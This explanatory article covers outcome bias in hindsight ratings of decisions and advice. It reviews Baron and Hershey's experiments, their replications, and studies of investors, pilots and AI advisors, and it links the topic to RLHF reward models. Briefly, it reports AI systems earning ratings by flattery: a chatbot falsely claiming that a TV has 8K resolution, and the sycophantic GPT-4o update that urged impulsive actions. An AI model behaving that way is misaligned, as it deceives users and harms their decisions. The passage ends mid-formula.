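# Outcome bias in hindsight ratings of advice and decisions

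## What is the difference between a good decision and a good outcome?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds no information about how good the decision was. Psychologists usually study it with short written cases. It matters wherever people judge decisions after the fact, including in malpractice suits, elections, and now the ratings that companies use to train AI systems that give advice.

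Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students at the University of Pennsylvania a now-standard example. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop work he enjoyed because of chest pain, which also limits his travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and were reminded to judge the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

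The physician made the same choice in both versions and knew the same things when he made it. Whether he chose well therefore doesn't depend on how the operation turned out, and we can judge his choice without knowing the result. Suppose we count only years of life and treat the life expectancies as actual lifespans. Without the operation, the man has ten years left, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of fifteen years and an 8% chance of none, for an average of 13.8. By this measure, the operation is the better choice as long as the risk of dying from it is below one in three. A patient who dreads an early death might still reasonably refuse, and Baron and Hershey settled on 8% after pilot tests because it made the choice look difficult.

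**Decision quality** is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could know at the time. **Luck** is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the information then available. In the bypass case, the reasonable expectation was 13.8 years. A man who survives gets 15 years, so he gains 1.2 years through luck, while a man who dies loses 13.8. Weighted by their probabilities of 92% and 8%, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, because the expectation already includes everything that was predictable.

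An **ex-ante judgment** of a decision uses only what was known before the outcome. Someone can make one years later, as long as the outcome doesn't influence it. The simplest way to ensure this is a **blind rating** by someone who doesn't know the outcome. An **ex-post judgment** is made by someone who does. Ex-post judgments can be sound. For example, a hospital may review a death in surgery and conclude that operating was right. Outcome bias occurs when the result changes the rating even though it adds no information about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey measure it as the rating after a good result minus the rating after a bad one, which is 0.90 for this physician. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the effect again with the same wording and 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023).

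In a passage that Baron and Hershey quote, Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", and one judges a bet by the stakes and the odds. Edwards called the point elementary, but people often call a decision bad when they only mean that it ended badly. They also confuse the quality of a decision with blame. In a 1966 study, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was greater. This need not be a mistake, because there can be good reasons to punish more severely when the harm is more severe. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking to keep blame and punishment out of the answers.

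### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, which is related to outcome bias but better known, is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 using short scenarios with several possible endings. He told some people which ending had occurred and asked them what probability people who had not been told would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

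Hindsight bias affects judgments of how likely something was, while outcome bias affects judgments of how well somebody chose. Baron and Hershey's diagram connects them by showing two paths from the outcome to the evaluation of the decision. One is direct. In the other, the outcome changes what the judge thinks the odds were, which in turn changes the evaluation.

Two people might both mark the physician down after the death, but for different reasons. Anna shows hindsight bias because she now feels that the operation must have been far riskier than 8%. If her estimate is now above one in three, her reasoning from it is correct by the count of years above, and her only error is the estimate. Ben shows outcome bias because he accepts the 8% figure, as he would have beforehand, but still marks the physician down.

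The difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias matters in practice because a remedy for one may not correct the other. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in the case to keep the outcome from affecting ratings through judges' probability estimates. The outcome could still affect ratings directly. This control is imperfect because, as they concede, some judges may not believe the case's description of the physician's information, though a judge who disbelieves it without good reason is still biased. Outside the laboratory, the odds are rarely stated, and the two biases can push a rating in the same direction.

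### Who knew what

Many people who judge decisions by their results are not biased. In a case from a 1981 study of how nurses judge poor performance, a nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient falls out. A supervisor who hears of the fall may infer that the patient was confused or restless that night, which the nurse at the bedside could see and the supervisor could not. A lower rating is then fair, because the fall is evidence of what the nurse knew.

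Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it, to separate such cases from real bias. *Actor information* is known only to the decision maker, at the time of the decision. *Judge information* is known only to the person who evaluates the decision later. *Joint information* is known to both. In the bypass case, the man's pain, his life expectancy and the 8% are joint information, and the outcome is judge information. There is no actor information, because the students had all the relevant information that the physician had.

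A difference between the students' ratings of the decision when the patient lives and when the patient dies shows bias only if the students have all the relevant information the physician had. If the physician had looked at a scan that the students never saw, a death would be some evidence that the scan had looked bad, and it would be reasonable to think less of the choice to operate. Without hidden information of this kind, the death gives the students no evidence about the quality of the decision.

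Showing that people pay attention to results is therefore not enough to establish outcome bias. A 1984 study found that managers count good outcomes among their criteria when they evaluate other managers' decisions. That may be reasonable, because the manager who made a decision usually knows things about it that the managers evaluating it do not. Even carefully worded medical cases leave a little room for the same doubt, since real medicine is seldom so clear cut. So Baron and Hershey also ran an experiment with money gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more for the decision maker to know.

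### What changes when the decision is advice

Advice puts a second person between the recommendation and the result. The advisor recommends, somebody else decides, and chance does the rest.

Baron and Hershey came close to this arrangement in their fourth experiment. The patient cannot decide and asks the physician, who knows that the patient will accept the advice. The staff of a large hospital then perform the operation, and the physician has no control over who performs it. Baron and Hershey added these details because participants in an earlier pilot without them had mentioned surgical skill as a reason for letting the outcome affect their view of the physician's competence. When someone else operates, the patient's death is not evidence that the physician lacks surgical skill.

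Unlike the patient in that experiment, real clients do not always follow advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial, led from the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, as did 62% of those who called their problem very severe. About a quarter did not report following it, and their later outcomes are poor evidence about what the model had recommended.

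The outcome of advice depends on the recommendation, how the person used it, and luck. The decision quality of a piece of advice is how good the recommendation was given what the advisor could know, including how this person was likely to use it. Baron and Hershey's students were bystanders, whereas someone who rates an AI system's advice a month later may have taken that advice and have to live with the result. Their experiments left open whether people show the same bias when they judge their own decisions.

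### How ratings train an AI system

The classic way to turn ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model that can already follow instructions produces two or more answers to the same question, and a rater marks which is better, sometimes on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Consumer products also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. Developers use a large collection of comparisons to train a second model, the **reward model**, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of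 being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance.

The reward model then takes the place of the rater. The language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The rater's reasons affect the language model only through these scores. Developers now use human ratings at this stage alongside judgments by other AI models and, in fields such as mathematics, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. No program can check in this way whether a man should have a heart operation or leave his job, so training on that kind of advice has to rely on someone's judgment.

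### Why some researchers want to wait for the consequences

Raters usually give their judgment straight away. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a serious mistake when rating advice. The value of advice depends entirely on what the user later does with it, so a rater at the end of the conversation must predict how things will go, and the conversation has already shaped that prediction. A system can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by raising the user's hopes. For example, if a system falsely tells a shopper who needs 8K resolution that a cheap television has it, the shopper will be pleased at first and discover the error only after the television arrives.

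Liang and colleagues describe this difference using two quantities. The *foresight value* of an interaction is how well the rater expects things to go, given what the rater believes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well a model of the world predicts things will go, where the advisor's claims cannot influence the prediction. An advisor can raise the foresight value through persuasion alone, but can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to act in ways that turn out better.

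OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably made the problem worse, though other changes contributed. The company began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

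The natural response is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how the advice turned out. A rating or preference given with that knowledge and used as training data is an **outcome-conditioned label**. Collecting such labels from real users is slow but possible. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for the follow-up. Collecting them this way also means letting people act on bad advice to learn that it was bad, so Liang and colleagues propose **hindsight simulation**, which shows raters simulated consequences before they rate.

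Either way, the rater now knows the outcome. In the television case, the chatbot deserves a low rating because it had the specifications during the conversation, so what the shopper discovers at home is actor information. In the bypass case, the death reveals nothing that the advisor could have known. A rater who learns only that things went badly may not be able to tell which kind of case it is. Baron and Hershey's students could tell, and they still rated the physician lower after the bad outcome.

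Suppose an AI system recommends the bypass to a hundred such men, in much the same words, and all of them accept. About 92 live and 8 die. If the people who rate the advice afterwards respond as the students did, the advice gets a mildly favourable rating about 92 times and a roughly neutral one about 8 times. The reward model has only the conversations as input, and nothing in them shows which men died. Training can either average the lower ratings into the score for recommending surgery or link them to phrasing that happened to be more common in those eight conversations.

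## How much does the outcome change the rating of the same decision?

The gap of 0.90 between the physician's two ratings comes from 20 students and a single pair of cases. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments, and the gap varied with the kind of decision and the question they asked about it. In the first four, every participant rated the same decisions with both good and bad endings. The table gives the average gap in each of these four, and that gap as a share of the scale's length.

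| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Average gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | A physician's decision to operate | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 8% |
| 2 | 41 | A patient's decision to have surgery | −30 to 30 | 4.15 | 7% |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 5% |
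| 4 | 25 | A physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 3% |

### Medical decisions

In the first experiment, each student rated 15 medical decisions, and Baron and Hershey placed matching cases as far apart in the questionnaire as they could. They collected 140 pairs of ratings in which only the outcome differed. Students rated the decision higher after the success in 44% of the pairs, higher after the failure in 9%, and the same both times in 46%. The average gap of 0.70 points includes the pairs rated the same. Without them, it is about 1.3 points.

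The gap was widest in a case about two diagnostic tests. A patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Treatment always works for A but works only a third of the time for B. Test 1 detects 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, while Test 2 detects 86% and 98%. With Test 1, the chance of successful treatment is half of 92% plus half of a third of 80%, or 59%. Test 2 also gives 59%, so neither test is better. The physician uses Test 1, and the result indicates disease A. When the treatment succeeded, students rated the choice of test −0.07, where zero means the two options are equally good. When it failed, they rated the same choice −1.30, which is worse than "incorrect, but not unreasonable".

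The outcome had no effect on the ratings of some decisions. When a physician ordered a pointless test before treating an infected foot, students rated the order 1.15 if the foot healed and 1.20 if it didn't. Outcomes also changed the students' ratings more when a physician, who is in the same position as an advisor, had made the decision (a gap of 0.80) than when patients had decided for themselves (0.48).

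Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but the gaps between their ratings of successes and failures ranged from 0.29 to 1.43.

The second experiment included a case in which raters also misjudged the decision itself. A woman has a 5% chance of having a certain cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women like her, 40 of the 50 with the cancer would test positive, and so would 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A positive result would therefore mean a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still too low for treatment.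 Since no result could change whether she is treated immediately, the physician should skip the X-ray.

Participants rated the physician who skipped the test −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated a physician who ordered the test and got a negative result 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. The outcome changed both ratings by several points, but the physician's choice changed them much more, and in the wrong direction. Hiding the outcome from these raters would have removed the outcome bias but not their larger error of favoring the physician who ordered the test.

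### Money gambles and foregone outcomes

The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, a difference of 14 points on a 60-point scale.

This design also let Baron and Hershey measure the effect of a **foregone outcome**, which is what would have happened under the option the decision maker turned down. In one pair of cases, the man took the $200 and then learned how the gamble would have ended. Participants rated his decision 15.1 if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won $300, although he received $200 in both cases. Over four such pairs, the average gap was 5.03, about half the gap for outcomes the man actually experienced.

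Baron and Hershey point out that foregone outcomes usually stay hidden in medicine, because nobody learns how a patient would have done without the operation. But a client whose financial advisor talked her out of buying a share can look up its price a year later.

Other factors could outweigh the outcome. In another case, the choice was between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200, which are worth the same on average. Participants rated the gamble 3.0 when it paid off. They rated taking the certain $100 more favorably, at 12.4, even when the gamble would have won.

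### Competence and trust

If participants took "bad decision" to mean one that ended badly, they were not wrong to rate it by its outcome. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked participants to predict how competent the physician would be at making decisions in future, and to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a doctor. They counted only ratings from participants who said afterwards that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

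Both gaps were small but statistically significant: 2.90 points out of 60 for the decision and 3.41 out of 100 for competence. In 62% of the pairs, participants gave the physician the same competence rating after both outcomes. Participants who marked the decision down more after a bad outcome also tended to mark down the physician's competence more, with a correlation of 0.85. The misreading of "bad decision" can't explain this, because a forecast of someone's competence isn't a description of how one patient fared.

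The fifth experiment is the closest to a choice of advisor, and each person in it saw only one outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision making to imagine that a fellow student would choose between gambles for both of them, with each winning $20 or nothing. To show how willing they were to let this student make two further choices, they answered yes or no to eight offers. At one end of the range they would receive $5 for agreeing, and at the other they would pay $5. They answered once before they knew anything about the student's choices, and again after learning how the first two had turned out.

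Each choice was between two decks of cards, and a red card won. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards. The other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. The fellow student always tried one deck first and then switched to the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

| First deck | Result | More willing to let the student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | Won both | 13 | 1 | 15 |
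| Mystery | Lost both | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary | Won both | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary | Lost both | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Baron and Hershey built the mystery-first version so that the loser was the better decision maker. If every mix of colours seems equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of red on its next draw to two in three, and drawing a black one lowers it to one in three. Moving to the ordinary deck, where the chance is even, therefore worsens the odds for a student who drew red and improves them for one who drew black. Participants nevertheless became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser. Only one of those who showed the bias gave the outcome as a reason, writing that the student "still beat the odds".

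About half of the participants in the mystery-first groups and about three-quarters in the ordinary-first groups didn't change their answers. An average effect can therefore come from a minority who react strongly, which could also happen when a developer pools the ratings of thousands of users.

### When each rater sees only one outcome

Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They showed each of their 692 online participants one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient had made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including what percentage of patients die from the operation (8%).

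The physician's average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.36. For the patient who decided for himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.86. The outcome again mattered more for the person who decided for someone else. Participants rated physician and patient almost equally after a success, so nearly all of the difference between them came from the ratings after a failure.

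Psychologists often compare gaps measured on different scales using Cohen's *d*, which divides each gap by the typical spread of the ratings. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient; by convention, anything above 0.8 is large. If the ratings followed bell curves, a *d* of 1.10 would mean that a randomly chosen person who read about the success had a 78% chance of rating the physician higher than a randomly chosen person who read about the death, compared with 50% if there were no outcome bias.

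Participants' ratings of the physician also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84). Nearly everyone approved after a success, but after a failure some held the death against him and others didn't.

For the same two comparisons in the 1988 experiment, Aiyer and colleagues calculate a *d* of 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. Effects were probably larger in the replication mainly because each participant saw only one outcome. Someone who rates both versions of a case may remember the first rating and repeat it, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had done. A participant who notices that only the ending differs can also guess what is being tested and, if they believe that endings shouldn't count, give both versions the same rating. Outside the laboratory, people nearly always see only one outcome and have no second version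 to compare it with, because an operation or an investment turns out only one way.

The replication by Aiyer and colleagues also differed from the original in using a single medical case, which may happen to produce a strong effect, and in recruiting online workers aged 19 to 78 instead of students on one campus.

Aiyer and colleagues also warn that a *d* from people who rated both versions isn't strictly comparable with a *d* from two separate groups. They use a different calculation to combine all the scenarios of the 1988 experiment and get 0.90, which is close to their own figures.

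Their participants also differed from Baron and Hershey's students in whether they thought outcomes should count. Every group averaged above 4 when asked whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a *d* of 0.64. That estimate is rough because the group is so small (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Some of the others may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible results of surgery, which a good decision maker should consider. But if they understood the question as Aiyer and colleagues meant it, most of them were following their own standard when they rated the physician lower after a failure.

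### When the rater's own money is at stake

Neither experiment on the bypass case collected ratings from people who didn't know the outcome, so their results don't show whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it. The participants also had nothing to gain or lose from the operation. Experiments with financial agents address both limitations.

In a laboratory in Tilburg, the Netherlands, 67 pairs of students played an investor and an agent. The agent divided the investor's 100 points between a safe asset that kept its value and a risky one. The risky asset gained 250% with a probability of one in three and lost everything otherwise, so it returned about 17% on average. The investor saw how much the agent had risked and could pay the agent a reward of up to 100 points from a separate fund. Because the same agent invested for them in all five rounds, investors had a selfish reason to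 reward the choices they liked.

Investors who set the reward before learning the result paid about 19 points on average. Those who set it afterwards paid 28.8 points when the risky asset had won, about 10 more, and 10.5 points when it had lost, about 8 less. Each extra point the agent had risked raised the reward by about half a point after a win, but the amount risked made no significant difference after a loss.

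Investors who have just won may simply feel generous. To rule this out, an online version with 297 people in the United States used an imaginary $10,000 and asked for ratings instead of payments. A financial advisor put either $1,500 or $8,500 into the same risky asset. On separate seven-point scales, participants rated their satisfaction with the decision and, if they knew it, with the outcome. Without knowing the outcome, they rated the $1,500 investment 4.39 and the $8,500 investment 2.39. Learning that the asset had won strongly raised ratings of the decision for both investments, even though participants rated the outcome separately. Learning that it had lost lowered them only modestly, and the drop for the $1,500 investment wasn't statistically significant.

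In these gambles, good luck raised ratings more than bad luck lowered them. The opposite may well be true in the bypass case, because success was the expected result there, with a probability of 92%, whereas the risky asset usually lost.

A third experiment, in Heidelberg, gave investors a clear standard for judging the agent. Each investor first said what share of risky investment was implied by each of five strategy labels, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and then asked for one of the strategies. An agent then invested up to €10 for them. Afterwards the investor saw the request, the investment and the result on one screen, and sent the agent a message saying how satisfied they were with the decision, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

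The 162 investors in this experiment rated their satisfaction with their agent on a scale where zero was neutral. Investors whose agent had departed from their request but got lucky and won gave an average of 1.1, significantly higher than the 0.6 from investors whose agent had followed their request but was unlucky and lost. When the agent had departed from the request and lost, the average was −0.2, close to neutral. Following the request made a significant difference to satisfaction only after a loss.

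### Pilots and coaches

Experts might be less prone to outcome bias, since they know from experience how often sound decisions end badly. Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) tested this in *All's Well That Ends Well?* by asking 60 pilots qualified to fly by instruments to judge hypothetical colleagues' weather-related decisions. Dolan (2024) describes the four scenarios in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*. In one, a pilot continues an approach although the weather radar shows heavy rain, and either lands safely or has to escape a downdraft. In another, a pilot lands in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions, and either stops safely or overshoots the runway.

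Pilots rated the decision as better and less risky when it ended well, and thought it more likely that they would have done the same. This was true of both experts, who had more than 2,000 hours in command, and pilots with fewer hours.

The risk ratings suggest hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. The scenarios are more like real flying than a roulette wheel is, but they can't separate the two biases as cleanly as Baron and Hershey's stated probabilities do.

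An earlier experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey, reported in The Psychologist, gave similar results. Pilots read about other pilots' decisions to fly or stay on the ground, and saw the same information those pilots had before take-off. They tended to judge a decision much more harshly if the flight ended in a crash. Walmsley and Gilbey worry that a pilot who unwisely sets out in bad weather and lands safely may conclude that the decision was wise and take the risk less seriously next time.

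In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied real decisions by professional basketball coaches, whose jobs depend on their choices. According to Aiyer and colleagues' summary, coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A team that loses by a point has played about as well as one that wins by a point, so both coaches have nearly the same evidence about their strategies. Unlike the students and pilots, these coaches were reacting to their own decisions and acting on the result.

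### Advisors with a lucky record

People choosing an advisor usually look at several past results instead of one. That should help, because luck tends to even out over a long record, but people also draw conclusions from very short records. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) showed that people will pay for predictions of plainly random events after seeing a short run of correct ones. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, cite that result and ask whether it matters who or what made the predictions.

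In one study, 900 people saw records of eight successes and failures, and the analysis used the answers of 810 of them. One group was told that the records came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a human forecaster, and a third from dice thrown against a fixed but unknown threshold. All three groups saw the same 24 records and said, for each one, whether they would count on the next result being a success.

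Herold and colleagues compared records of five or six successes with mirror-image records of two or three. Participants who believed a human had made the predictions counted on the next success 61 percentage points more often after the better record. The difference was 56 points for the AI model and 30 for the dice. The human and AI groups did not differ significantly in a simple comparison, but they did in a regression that used every answer separately, where the AI fell between the human and the dice.

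Some reaction to these records is reasonable, because several successes with the dice suggest a low threshold and several correct predictions may suggest skill. But eight predictions are weak evidence, since someone guessing by coin toss will get five or more right about 36% of the time.

The second part of the experiment comes closer to testing whether people judge an advisor by luck. Herold and colleagues told participants how many of their 24 answers had been correct. They had arranged the ninth results so that the most popular answers were right for a randomly chosen half of the participants and wrong for the other half. Everyone then chose whether a human or an AI model would supply one last record. Among those who had been seeing AI predictions, 65% chose AI again after good feedback and 47% after bad feedback. Among those who had been seeing human predictions, 25% chose a human again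 after good feedback and 12% after bad feedback. The effect of the feedback did not differ significantly between AI and human predictions.

### AI advisors

There is little evidence on advice from AI. Herold and colleagues measured participants' expectations and choices of source but did not have them rate a recommendation. In none of the experiments below did people rate advice they had taken from an AI when they had all the information the AI had and only luck varied.

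*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) comes closest to testing outcome bias in ratings of an algorithm's advice. In the experiment, an investor hands a risky decision to an agent, who can make it personally or leave it to an algorithm. The investor then rewards or penalises the agent, either before or after learning the result. The result strongly influenced the payments of investors who knew it, whether the agent or the algorithm had decided, so using the algorithm didn't protect the agent from outcome bias. But even when the algorithm decided, investors were judging the person who had chosen to rely on it, and the algorithm made an investment instead of explaining a recommendation in conversation.

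*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a somewhat different pattern for people who delegate a task that affects someone else. Participants judged the delegator less harshly for a bad outcome if a machine rather than a human had caused the failure, but after a good outcome it made no difference which had done the task. So a bad outcome may lower the delegator's rating less when the task is delegated to a machine, though people don't necessarily shift the blame to the machine.

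Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine buying a plane ticket, a winter jacket or shares with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Every story ended badly, after the buyer either followed advice that proved wrong or rejected advice that proved right. Participants then rated their willingness to use the advisor again on a scale from 1 to 5. After following wrong advice, the averages were 1.86 for the algorithm and 2.04 for the expert, which is not a significant difference. After rejecting advice that proved right, the averages were 3.56 and 3.95.

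The buyer lost out in every story, so participants were reacting to more than the bad ending. They may have been judging the advisor by whether the forecast came true. Stachowicz and Idzikowska can't separate the effect of the forecast's accuracy from the effect of the buyer having followed the advice, because the two always changed together. Participants also didn't know what the advisor had known about future prices, so they could fairly treat a wrong forecast as some evidence of poor skill.

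In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) compared how people perceive allocations of university topics by an AI system and by a human. People's perceptions depended on whether the result was favourable, but not on who had decided. This fits the idea that people treat AI and human decision makers alike, but it is weak evidence of outcome bias because the topic a student receives is the decision itself, so luck can't affect the outcome after the decision is made.

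With more than one AI advisor, people also have to work out which one to hold responsible. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defence. Each minute, both advisors recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player decided. Players saw the final score only after a series of these decisions. They changed their approach more after a bad game than after a good one, but often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss and blamed the wrong advisor.

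## Why do people judge by outcomes, and when are they right to?

People often have little except results to go on, because a client can't watch a fund manager think and a patient can't check a surgeon's reading of a scan. Baron and Hershey suspected that this is the main source of outcome bias. People learn the useful rule that bad results often come from bad decisions, then apply it even when they already know everything the decision maker knew. They may also learn the rule by seeing others punished for reasonable decisions that ended badly. Some participants who thought outcomes should count cited the rule as their reason.

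Economists have proposed a similar explanation. In a 2013 model by Gurdal and colleagues, described in Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), people who can see exactly what someone did still react as if they couldn't, which is the more familiar situation. This would help explain why outcomes changed the ratings of physicians more than those of patients who decided for themselves, since physicians usually know things that their judges don't. But people may also just hold professionals to a stricter standard.

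Some people seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One of Baron and Hershey's participants wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". In a 1975 study by Ellen Langer, people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves, as though their choice had improved its chances. Baron and Hershey didn't test whether this belief leads people to judge by outcomes, but Brownback and Kuhn later found that people expect a lucky person to work harder in general than an unlucky one who made the same effort.

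An outcome can also make some arguments more salient. A death on the operating table calls attention to the risk of surgery, and that risk stays vivid when someone judging the decision tries to imagine not knowing the result. When Baron and Hershey asked participants how important various arguments were, good outcomes strengthened the case for physicians' decisions to operate and for gambles, but not for patients' decisions or diagnostic tests. Salience therefore explains only part of the bias.

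Regret may add to the effect. According to regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982, people choose partly by comparing what each option would give them under the same events. Someone thinking of buying a share weighs the regret of missing a rise against the regret of owning it during a fall. Both possibilities matter before the decision, but once the price has fallen, a person judging the decision may give too much weight to the fall. This would explain why participants gave a man who took a guaranteed $200 a lower rating when the gamble he had turned down would have won.

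### How much hindsight explains

An outcome can also change a rating through hindsight bias. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) measured how much of the effect comes from this bias. In their main story, Ms. Russel houses the workers on her strawberry farm near a river that flooded two years ago. She expects no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for the workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

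Each of 169 participants read one ending. They rated how likely a flood had been, whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect none, whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (the measure of negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. The flood ending made all these ratings less favourable to her. The effect sizes (*d*) were 0.66 for the likelihood of a flood, 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

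Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Once they accounted for participants' views of her reasons and negligence, the flood had no significant further effect on blame. For punishment, judgments of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the effect. *They should have known better* reports a similar pattern for a driver. The outcome had a fairly small effect on blame, mostly through judgments of negligence, but a substantial effect of its own on punishment.

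Mediation analysis can't establish which judgment came first. Someone who wants to blame Ms. Russel may raise their estimate of the risk to justify doing so. Fixing the probability is a better test. Kneer and Skoczeń did this in another experiment by adding an expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5%. The ending then made no significant difference to participants' ratings of probability or negligence. It still affected blame (*d* = 0.38) and punishment (*d* = 0.63), but only about half as much as before. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, fixing the probability reduced both effects by only about a quarter.

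These reductions are rough, because they compare separate groups of people, and more than half of the participants who heard the expert on floods still put the probability above 5%. Even so, hindsight seems to explain a good part, but not all, of the effect on blame. It can't explain the roulette-wheel results, since everyone knew the odds.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found almost no sign of this route in a real case. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, 282 people in Britain and Germany rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to award them to London was. People who thought the Games had gone better also rated the decision higher (a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). Those who found the success more foreseeable rated the decision higher too, but this was a separate effect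 that explained almost none of the link between ratings of the outcome and the decision. However, everyone was judging the same Games, so the correlation could arise without outcome bias if, for example, people who like London praised both the event and the decision.

### What a result reveals about an advisor

Outcomes can be good evidence of whether an advisor is careful. Suppose that careful advisors succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 50%, and that a judge has no idea which kind an advisor is. Out of 100 advisors of each kind, 80 careful and 50 careless ones would succeed, so the chance that a successful advisor is careful is 80 in 130, or about 62%. Of the 70 who would fail, 20 are careful, so the chance after a failure is about 29%.

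The failure changes the judge's estimate more than the success does, because careless advisors fail 2.5 times as often as careful ones, while careful advisors succeed only 1.6 times as often as careless ones. The ratios don't depend on what the judge believed at the start, but they change the estimate less if the judge was already fairly sure that the advisor was careful.

| Chance that the advisor was careful, before the result | After a success | After a failure |
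|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 80% | 86% | 62% |
| 95% | 97% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge who already knows that the advisor was careful should not change their mind at all when the advice fails, since careful advisors fail one time in five.

### Paying for results

Economists face a similar problem when they ask how an employer should pay someone whose effort the employer can't see. A fixed wage gives the employee no financial reason to work hard. Pay that depends on results does, but it also exposes the employee to luck, and most people want extra pay for taking that risk. Bengt Holmström worked out how to balance the two in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In the simpler version in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the employee chooses between high and low effort, and the employer wants high effort. The best pay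 *s* for a result *x* then satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = a + b × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

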